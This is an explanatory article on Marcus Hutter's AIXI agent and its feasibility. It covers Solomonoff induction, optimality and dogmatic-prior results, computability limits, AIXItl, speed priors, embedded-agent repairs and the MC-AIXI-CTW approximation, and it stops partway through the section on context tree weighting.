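# AIXI and Practical Machine Learning: How Feasible Are Formal Designs for General AI?

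## What is AIXI, and what makes an approach to general AI "neat"?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an artificial agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could produce. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines two older theories to define the agent: Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict an unknown sequence, and the theory of how to choose actions when the odds are known. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's weighted mixture of beliefs about its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI in full, though a scaled-down version, MC-AIXI-CTW, has learned simple games. AIXI remains the best-known attempt to derive general AI, meaning a system that can handle the wide range of problems people handle, from a single principle, so it is the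 natural test case for whether such designs could lead to real machines.

Hutter started by imagining unlimited computing power. Perfect chess would become trivial, since a machine could search every line of play. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would still not be trivial, because nobody has stated those problems exactly enough for a machine to search for the answer. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for how to state them exactly.

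### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s called the two temperaments in their field "neat" and "scruffy". *Who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), an online discussion, traces the words to a 1981 conference paper by Robert Abelson of Yale, who credited them to his colleague Roger Schank. Abelson's neat wants things to be "orderly and predictable", while the scruffy takes life as it comes. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who joined the discussion, remembered the split as one between Stanford, where researchers relied on logic, theorem provers and general-purpose planners, and MIT, where the prevailing view under Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert was that clean general methods could not work and that programs needed a great deal of knowledge about each domain.

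Researchers who take a neat approach to general AI try to derive the whole system from one formal principle and to prove properties of the result. Those who take a scruffy approach combine whatever methods work in tests. AIXI is about as neat as a design can be, as is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change worthwhile. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called the theory behind AIXI "top-down" because it begins with a formal definition of intelligence and derives from it a fully specified, essentially unique agent.

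Minsky thought this the wrong ambition. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) complained that AI researchers wanted to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible, and urged them to "take our cue from biology rather than from physics". In his account, the brain is made of thousands of specialised subsystems working together, and a mind that relied on a single scheme would have no way to recover when the scheme failed. Hutter grants that human intelligence may well be messy, but his claim for AIXI is that *ideal* rational behaviour has a simple description. One can therefore accept Hutter's definition of the ideal and still believe, with Minsky, that any machine people manage to build will be a patchwork of specialised parts.

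Neural networks fit neither label well. A neural network is a web of simple numerical units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Training follows one rule: measure the error, then nudge every weight in the direction that reduces it. That much is neat. But Sloman observed that networks built on tidy mathematics behaved, on any problem of real difficulty, in ways that were "pretty scruffy and hard to understand". Minsky named the same trouble the Problem of Opacity: whatever a network knows sits in its numerical weights, where nothing outside the network can get at it. (Minsky also expected uniform networks to stop coping once problems grew large enough, an expectation that the far larger networks of the 2020s have done little to confirm.)

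Gonçalves and Cozman (2021), in *The Future of AI*, point out that the success of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, revived the old debate between neats and scruffies. In the 1995 edition of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned the view that the field's turn to rigorous statistics was a victory for the neats. In the 2020 edition, they suggest that the emphasis on deep learning "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies".

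### From program length to prediction

Hutter's construction begins with an agent and an environment, which is whatever the agent interacts with. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which Hutter wrote with Shane Legg, illustrates this with a coin game. Before two coins settle, a player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins another guess may pay better, and a good player will notice this after a few rounds.

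If the player knew the coins' bias, choosing well would be arithmetic. The difficulty lies in not knowing what sort of environment one is in, and Hutter's answer to that rests on program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length, and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs $p$. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other.

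Solomonoff turned length into probability. Imagine writing a program for $U$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so every extra bit halves its weight. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk means that anything may follow $x$. This formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, but also keeps every other explanation that fits, at a lower weight.

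Solomonoff induction predicts by Bayesian updating from this prior. After each new symbol, it eliminates every program whose output disagrees with the data and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. It then gives each possible next symbol a probability equal to the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it.

Take a sequence $x$ that some program can compute, such as the binary digits of π, and score each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. The log losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the whole sequence. That probability is at least $2^{-K(x)}$, because the shortest program for $x$ is one of the terms in the sum, so the total log loss never exceeds $K(x)$ bits. If the shortest program has 100 bits, the total loss is at most 100 bits however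 long the sequence runs, and the probability given to the correct next symbol must approach one. Hutter states the bound in terms of squared errors, which add up to no more than about 35 for the same sequence. For sequences that are partly random, Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge on the true probabilities, provided some program can compute those probabilities.

### The AIXI equation

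A predictor only watches. An agent changes what happens next, so Hutter let the candidate programs take the agent's actions as input and added a planner on top. In its simplest form, AIXI chooses its action in cycle $k$ by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program that represents a possible environment. Given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it returns observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that reproduce the history so far and then produce one particular future. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from this sum when the history contradicts them. The square bracket holds the total reward from the current cycle $k$ to the final cycle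 $m$, the horizon. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages across the environment's possible responses, each $\max$ picks the best action at that point, and $\arg\max$ returns the action itself instead of its value.

This method, called expectimax planning, alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over possible responses, down to a fixed horizon. It resembles a chess program's look-ahead, with an uncertain world in place of the opponent. Because each later choice depends on the responses before it, the plan accounts for what the agent will have learned by then.

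As a simple example, suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers and has two pulls. The example uses only three programs instead of the infinitely many in the real equation.

| Program | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Weight | Share at the start | Share after left pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1 every time | 0 every time | 1/8 | 32/41 | refuted |
| 5 bits | 0 every time | 1/2 every time | 1/32 | 8/41 | 8/9 |
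| 8 bits | 0 in cycle 1, then 1 | 0 every time | 1/256 | 1/41 | 1/9 |

Pulling the right lever first yields a total of 1 in every case. If the 5-bit program is true, the right lever pays 1/2 now and 1/2 again. If either of the others is true, it pays nothing now, but the agent then knows that the left lever will pay 1. The total from pulling the left lever first depends on whether the simplest program is true. If it is, which has probability 32/41, the left lever pays 1 now and 1 again. Otherwise, with probability 9/41, it pays nothing now, and the best follow-up is worth 4/9 on average, as the next step shows. The expected total is (32 × 2 + 9 × 4/9)/41 = 68/41, or about 1.66, so AIXI pulls left.

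If the lever gives no reward, that observation refutes the 3-bit program, and the two remaining weights, 1/32 and 1/256, rescale to 8/9 and 1/9. The right lever is now worth 8/9 × 1/2 = 4/9 and the left lever 1/9 × 1 = 1/9, so AIXI pulls the right one. AIXI does not always choose the action that is best under the most probable program, though. If that program had predicted a reward of 1/10 from the right lever, that lever would be worth about 0.09 against 0.11 for the left, and AIXI would pull the left one because of a program to which it assigns a probability of 1/9.

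### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI is optimal in the sense that it achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the universal prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report). Hutter presented universal optimality in 2003 as a claim to be made precise and supported, and it took some years to establish how much of it held. No agent could be the best in every environment, because one environment may forever punish any agent that starts by pulling left, another may do the same to any agent that starts by pulling right, and a new agent cannot know which of them it is in. An agent that already knows a particular environment can easily beat AIXI there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car: nobody would want to ride in one driven by AIXI,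 even though a purpose-built driving system would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

Legg and Hutter made the same average into a measure of intelligence. Their informal definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the formal version, the Legg-Hutter measure, reads:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action given its history; $E$ is the set of computable environments; $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment μ; and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of the policy in μ. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, would score very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment, which has little weight in the measure, and is useless in the rest.

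AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wrote their sum as the expected reward in the mixture ξ, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that quantity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result unsurprising for this reason, and places AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises the same quantity, at the bottom of the scale. The score is therefore evidence of AIXI's intelligence only to the extent that the prior is trustworthy.

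*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of reference machine, which matters little in Solomonoff induction, can make AIXI perform very badly. For any computable policy, however bad, one can construct a universal prior that puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. As long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a very small threshold, AIXI with this prior does not deviate, so it never sees evidence against that environment and never lowers its weight. AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence scale can then be arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is computed with a different reference machine.

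The prior in this proof is contrived, and a sensible-looking machine might well yield a sensible agent. But nobody has found a principle for choosing the right machine, so the theory cannot exclude the bad ones. Hutter had earlier proved AIXI Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart.

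Even unlimited experience does not always make AIXI perform well. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a theorem of Tor Lattimore and Hutter that applies to every deterministic policy, including AIXI. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, such a policy will in some environments keep falling short of the best attainable value by close to a quarter of the scale, however long it runs. The weak point is exploration. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as exploring automatically, since an action that resolves uncertainty can lead to higher rewards later. Leike and Hutter think it explores too little. Both can be right, because AIXI explores exactly as much as its prior makes worthwhile, and that may not be enough in the environment it is actually in.

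### How a large language model is made

Developers build large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, differently. They start with a neural network of billions of weights and an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program looks up the token that came next, computes the log loss (one bit if the network gave that token a probability of one half, about ten bits if it gave one in a thousand), and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After a very large number of these steps, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often add software that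 lets the model use tools, search and work through a plan. Both approaches therefore use prediction and reward, but AIXI's equation fixes the predictor and the planner in advance, whereas no formula specifies what a trained network will do, and its developers find out by testing it. AIXI also plans by reasoning explicitly about what each possible environment would do next, while the dominant methods of practical reinforcement learning, as Kim and Lee note, learn directly from experience which actions earn reward. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, acknowledge that a significant gap remains between the theory of AIXI and current practice.

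### Two arguments against neat designs

According to the component argument, a formal design assumes a component that solves the hard part of the problem. AIXI assumes a predictor that weighs every computable environment, and building a usable predictor of that kind may be most of the work of building general AI.

According to the incentive argument, people who could build such a component would rather apply it to nearer-term technologies than install it in a formal general agent.

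## What would a computer need in order to run AIXI?

A computer that ran AIXI exactly would need a predictor that covers every program, a planner that follows every possible future up to the horizon, and a reference machine whose program lengths give sensible starting weights. It would also have to be outside the world it acts on, because AIXI's equation assumes a separation between agent and environment that no physical machine has. Hutter designed a computable alternative, AIXItl, but it has its own drawbacks. Faster hardware would ease only some of these difficulties.

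| Requirement | What stands in the way | Would more computing power help? |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor covering every program | No algorithm computes it exactly | Partly: estimates improve, but nobody can tell how close they are |
| A planner that follows every future | The number of futures grows exponentially with the horizon | Yes, very slowly |
| A search through all short programs (AIXItl) | The number of programs doubles with every extra bit | Yes, very slowly |
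| A good reference machine | Nobody has a principle for choosing one | No |
| A place outside the world | Every real computer is part of the world | No |

### A predictor that covers every program

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic, but the argument applies to any predictor a computer can run. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version in *Solomonoff Induction*. We can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the sequence so far and adding whichever value, 0 or 1, it gives the lower probability, or either one if they tie. A computer can carry out this procedure, so the sequence has a computable pattern. But the predictor never learns that pattern, because it gives each bit in the sequence a probability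 of at most one half, however long the sequence gets.

Suppose a computable predictor is a 10,000-bit program. A slightly longer program can generate the sequence that defeats it by running the predictor at each step and writing the bit with the lower predicted probability. Solomonoff induction's total log loss on that sequence would be little more than 10,000 bits. The computable predictor loses at least one bit per symbol, so its total loss grows without limit and is at least a million bits after a million symbols.

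The argument does not depend on speed or memory, so it also holds for every future computer. The limit matters less in practice, because the sequence that defeats a predictor is produced by running that same predictor, and the weather is not produced that way. An opponent with a copy of the agent's program can produce such a sequence, so the limit matters most where agents face one another.

If a Bayesian mixture gives a predictor a starting weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most ten bits on any sequence, however long. A mixture of all computable predictors would therefore nearly match every one of them, but by Putnam's argument, no computer can run it. A program also cannot list all the computable predictors and nothing else, because some candidate programs run forever without giving an answer and no general test can identify them all.

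A weaker standard is computability in the limit. A quantity is limit computable if it has an *anytime algorithm*, a program that gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it and whose answers converge to the correct one. The universal prior of a string $x$ has such an algorithm. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, and so on, adding $2^{-l}$ to a running total whenever a program of $l$ bits prints an output beginning with $x$. The total only rises, and it approaches the true value. But nobody can tell how far it still has to rise, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print $x$ on the next one. Prediction is even harder, because the probability of the next symbol is one such total divided by another, and the ratio can move either way as both rise. Hutter described the convergence as extremely slow and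 of no direct practical use.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since an ideal that no algorithm can approach is useless as a guide to practical research. The paper shows that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited lifetime, does not meet this standard. Part of the reason is that two actions whose estimated values agree to a million decimal places may be exactly equal or may differ at the next place, and determining which is harder than finding the better of two unequal actions. The rest of the reason is that some programs in AIXI's mixture produce a few observations and then stop producing any, while the original definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. An agent that follows this definition would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by zero reward forever over a reward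 of 1 after which the environment ends.

Leike and Hutter fixed both faults by counting every reward the agent receives, whether or not the history continues, and by settling for an agent whose expected reward is always within a small fixed margin of the best attainable. That agent is limit computable. No version of AIXI is computable, and their proof of this is related to Putnam's. Suppose a computer could work out AIXI's actions. Then some computable environment gives no reward while the agent takes exactly those actions, and full reward forever once it departs from them. As AIXI keeps receiving zero reward, it learns to expect almost nothing from continuing. But this environment has positive weight in the prior, its predictions have all been correct, and it predicts full reward for departing. AIXI must therefore eventually depart, which contradicts the assumption that the unrewarded actions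 are the ones AIXI takes.

In August 2026, the gap between the ideal predictor and an algorithm for it narrowed slightly. In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, Cole Wyeth (2026) gave an anytime algorithm for a mixture of all computable probability distributions, which Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured to be impossible. The difficulty was that many programs do not compute a probability distribution. Wyeth's algorithm reads each program's output as a series of narrowing intervals for the probabilities of strings and keeps checking that the intervals are consistent. If the intervals conflict or the program stalls, the algorithm keeps the finite list of intervals it has and fills in the rest by a fixed rule. This replaces the output of broken programs with valid distributions and leaves sound programs unchanged. Because there is no general way to tell a stalled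 program from a slow one, the algorithm has to keep revising its answer and works only in the limit.

This mixture does as well in the long run as every computable predictor, and its probabilities always sum to one, so an AIXI built on it would have no environments that stop producing percepts. Wyeth points out that Putnam's argument also applies to anytime predictors, so no anytime predictor can match all the others. Wyeth also notes that having a second credible candidate for the ideal prior weakens the case that Solomonoff's is uniquely natural.

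### A planner that follows every future

Even with a perfect predictor in hand, the expectimax planner has to consider every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon (a percept is one observation together with its reward). The number of branches is

$$(\text{actions} \times \text{percepts})^{\text{horizon}}$$

If a robot has 4 possible moves and 16 possible percepts, planning 10 steps ahead involves $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, branches. A computer evaluating a billion branches per second would need about 36 years to choose a single move.

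More computing power does help here, since the number is finite and a large enough machine would get the exact answer. But a machine 64 times as fast can plan only one step further. Sixteen percepts is also very few. A camera with a 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels can produce $2^{100}$ different images, about $10^{30}$, and a planner that allowed for each of them could not finish planning one step ahead.

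Planning is hard even when the environment is known in advance. Chess has simple, fully known rules, yet Hutter remarks that a program searching every line of play within a reasonable time plays very poorly. Leike and Hutter cite hardness results for environments that show the agent only part of their state. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide it. These difficulties affect planning under uncertainty in general, including AIXI's. Practical systems therefore use approximations. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, samples a small number of futures and replaces the universal predictor with context tree weighting, which requires much less computation.

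### AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle

AIXItl, Hutter's computable alternative to AIXI, considers all programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle and treats each one as a complete agent. In every cycle, it takes the action of the program with the highest proven lower bound on expected future reward. Any planning happens inside the candidate programs.

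To make the candidate programs comparable, Hutter has each one output an action and an estimate of the total reward it would go on to collect. If AIXItl simply chose the program with the highest estimate, a worthless program that always printed an enormous number would win every time. AIXItl therefore accepts only programs that have a proof, in a fixed formal system, that their estimates never exceed the true expected reward under the universal mixture.

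1. Before the first cycle, write out every binary string of length $l_P$, a separate limit on the length of proofs. Check which strings are valid proofs that some program never overestimates, and keep those programs.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far. Stop any program that exceeds $t$ steps and set its estimate to zero.
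4. Take the action that came with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Since no estimate can be too high, the highest one is the best guarantee available. This can be proved even though no computer can calculate the true expected reward, because that reward can be approximated from below, like the running total for the universal prior. An estimate taken at any stage of the approximation is provably not too high. Given enough time and long enough proofs, such estimates come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

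By Hutter's theorem, AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. Roughly, if some program of $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle can match human intelligence, and a short enough proof backs its estimates, then AIXItl can match it too. Hutter also lists caveats. A program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high estimate, in which case AIXItl would not select it. A program's estimates might be sound but have no proof, or only a proof longer than $l_P$. And because the winning program can change from one cycle to the next, a program must be able to continue a strategy that another began.

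The time per cycle is of order $t \times 2^l$, because there are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits and each may run for $t$ steps. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, each program is shorter than a full text message, but there are about $10^{301}$ of them. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations since it began. Running each program for a single step would take $10^{181}$ times as many. With $10^{120}$ steps, $l$ could be at most about 399 bits, or fifty characters of text, even if each program ran for only one step. Each doubling of computing power adds one bit to $l$, while a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits.

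Requiring a proof may leave few programs to run, which would reduce the computation in each cycle. But AIXItl must first find those programs by checking all $2^{l_P}$ candidate proofs, which takes time of order $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program itself, so Hutter expects this set-up stage to take far longer than everything that follows. If proofs run to 10,000 bits, there are about $10^{3010}$ strings to check before the agent takes its first action. AIXItl therefore shows that a design can be fully computable and still be impossible to run on any computer that could exist.

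### A prior that counts running time

AIXItl cuts off long and slow programs at fixed limits. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gentler way to restore computability in 2002, the *speed prior*, which lowers a program's weight according to how long it runs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied Schmidhuber's version along with a variant of their own:

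$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print it. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps therefore has the same weight as a 120-bit program that finishes in one step.

Dividing each program's weight by its running time removes the obstacle that made the universal prior incomputable. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print $x$ later, but all the programs that take more than a billion steps together contribute less than a billionth to the probability of $x$. A computer can therefore stop at that point with a known limit on its error.

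The guarantees are only slightly weaker than Solomonoff's if some program generates the sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The number of wrong predictions then grows at most with the logarithm of the length, so the bound is only about twice as large after a million symbols as after a thousand. Solomonoff induction makes a limited number of errors in total, but no algorithm can compute it.

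Even a computable prior can take too long to compute in practice. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, and the variant takes doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Filan and colleagues proved that neither runs in polynomial time, and Putnam's construction shows why. If a speed prior did run in polynomial time, one could use it to generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which each bit is the one it predicts to be less likely. The predictor should make few errors on any sequence generated that quickly, but it would get every bit of this one wrong. More generally, a predictor with guarantees for a whole class of sequences needs more computation than it takes to generate any sequence in the class.

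The one exception is that Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to compute as long as the data come from a sequence that is computable in polynomial time. But Filan and colleagues could not show that it predicts well when the data are partly random. Their own variant does predict well on such data, but it takes exponential time even on easy sequences. With either prior, AIXI would still have to search the planner's branches.

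### A reference machine that does not mislead the agent

Each prior so far depends on the choice of reference machine. With a poor choice, a predictor makes only a fixed number of extra errors, because the data correct it. An agent sees only the data its own actions produce, so it may never see the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter used this difference to build the priors that make AIXI keep following an arbitrary policy.

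In this construction, the "hell" environment, which gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from the policy, has a weight of 1/2. AIXI's ordinary mixture has a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The weights need not sum to one. The two make identical predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, so the ordinary mixture's share after rescaling stays at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ throughout that time.

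Rewards range from 0 to 1. Following the policy earns the same under both hypotheses. A departure earns nothing in hell and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is just under 0.01 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep following a policy indefinitely if it expects the policy to earn a hundredth of the maximum reward, and it may never take an exploratory action. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior* because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

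As a result, AIXI can do worse than random guessing. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the favoured policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then settles for an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. Given a row of slot machines, it can stay forever at any machine that pays something. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it, but it also doesn't plan ahead.

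Contrived machines could be restricted by requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine each be able to imitate the other with a short interpreter, but some dogmatic machines would still pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The interpreter that lets the standard machine imitate the dogmatic one is long only if the favoured policy is complicated, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. The requirement is also circular, because it presupposes a standard machine when the question was which machine to treat as standard. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by ranking machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but found that no stable ranking exists.

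Another remedy is to add deliberate exploration to AIXI's planning, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the best attainable in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a limit-computable agent with this property. For a machine in the real world, however, such exploration may be worse than dogmatism, because BayesExp has to try actions that by its own estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the performance standard by entering a trap, a situation with no way out, because once inside it does as well as any agent could from there.

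No amount of computing power can correct a prior that leads to a bad policy, because the prior is an input to the calculation. A larger computer would compute the same policy more accurately.

### A place outside the world

None of AIXI's candidate programs contains AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is running their mind. A robot's processor, by contrast, is part of the robot's environment, where a falling hammer can break it.

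AIXI can represent some of this danger. One of its candidate programs might predict that the reward will be zero from the moment a hammer hits a certain metal box. But AIXI cannot represent that its own decisions come from inside the box. Its equation has a "max" at every future step, so every plan is calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing the best action, whatever happens to its hardware. The plan would therefore not account for damage that left the robot moving but changed how it chose. AIXI also cannot easily learn about such damage from experience, since an agent that has never lost its processor has no direct data on what follows.

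AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Those hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI is not, so they exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI as an opponent. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, has the same problem because it considers only programs that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, and it takes vastly more than $t$ steps itself.

Adding computing power makes an agent bigger but never puts it on equal terms with its world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, modelled an agent as a finite pattern inside a world that can carry out any computation. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes colour according to its eight neighbours. An agent there occupies a finite patch of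 cells and has an unlimited number of cells outside it. They proved that the agent's capacity always constrains it, however large the patch.

### Attempts to put the agent inside the world

The most direct repair is to let the universal prior predict the agent's actions along with its observations, as if one program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. People had generally assumed that it would fail, and they checked this in a very simple environment where the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule because the rule is one of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes confident that the reward will match the action.

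The proof uses action sequences that no program can compute, so the predictor has difficulty accounting for the actions even though the rewards are trivial. The lost probability goes to programs that print the action and then print nothing more. Rescaling the probabilities at every step so that they sum to one fixes this, and the predictor then learns the copying rule, along with every other computable deterministic environment. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open question. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

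In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, proposed a more thorough repair. They gave the agent and its hypothetical environments access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the oracle itself. This raises the same paradox as Putnam's, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then produce the opposite. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering borderline questions at random, with odds that make its answers consistent.

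With a reflective oracle, AIXI belongs to the same class as its hypotheses, and one AIXI can reason about another. Unexpectedly, this version of AIXI also has an anytime algorithm, because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. No one has shown as good a result for the original AIXI without allowing a margin of error. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach may be underappreciated.

The fullest attempt so far is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Google that included Hutter. It replaces environments with "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns. The agent starts out uncertain about itself as well as the world, and it predicts its own actions the same way it predicts observations. In principle, a universe can include a hammer blow that changes what the agent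 does next, which AIXI's equation cannot express. Reflective oracles again ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, even when it contains other agents of the same type.

An agent that predicts its own actions behaves differently towards others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When two copies of one agent play, standard game theory treats their choices as independent and recommends betrayal. An agent that models itself as part of the universe treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that this follows from the preference for short programs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents and so receives more weight. Decision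 theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, so not everyone will accept this as a repair.

Genewein and colleagues (2026) credit this work with addressing both AIXI's absence from its own world model and its inability to reason about other agents like itself. That seems fair as theory, but the work does not bring the agent any closer to running on a computer. An agent with a reflective oracle still has no limit on its computing time, which Wyeth and Hutter consider the serious remaining weakness of the approach. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which a system redesigns itself to become more capable. A real machine might rewrite its own code to think faster, but an agent with unlimited time to think has no such reason, so the theory explains little about one of the main things that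 being a physical computer makes possible.

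## How well have scaled-down versions of AIXI performed?

Scaled-down versions of AIXI have learned to play small games almost perfectly, and two have learned to contain a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people. None of these direct approximations has learned from camera images or recorded sound. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first one that runs on an ordinary computer. It keeps AIXI's division into prediction and planning but uses methods that need less computation, predicting with context tree weighting and planning by searching through randomly sampled futures. In 2013, a neural network with much less theory behind it learned to play video games from screen pixels.

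### A predictor made of context trees

Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, predicts each bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. Its basic model is a suffix tree, a set of rules that each cover one possible ending. A small tree might have three rules: one for sequences that end in 1, one for those that end in 10 and one for those that end in 00. Each rule gives a probability that the next bit is 1, and the algorithm learns that probability by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a given ending so far, the estimate is

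$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

After one zero and three ones, for example, it is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

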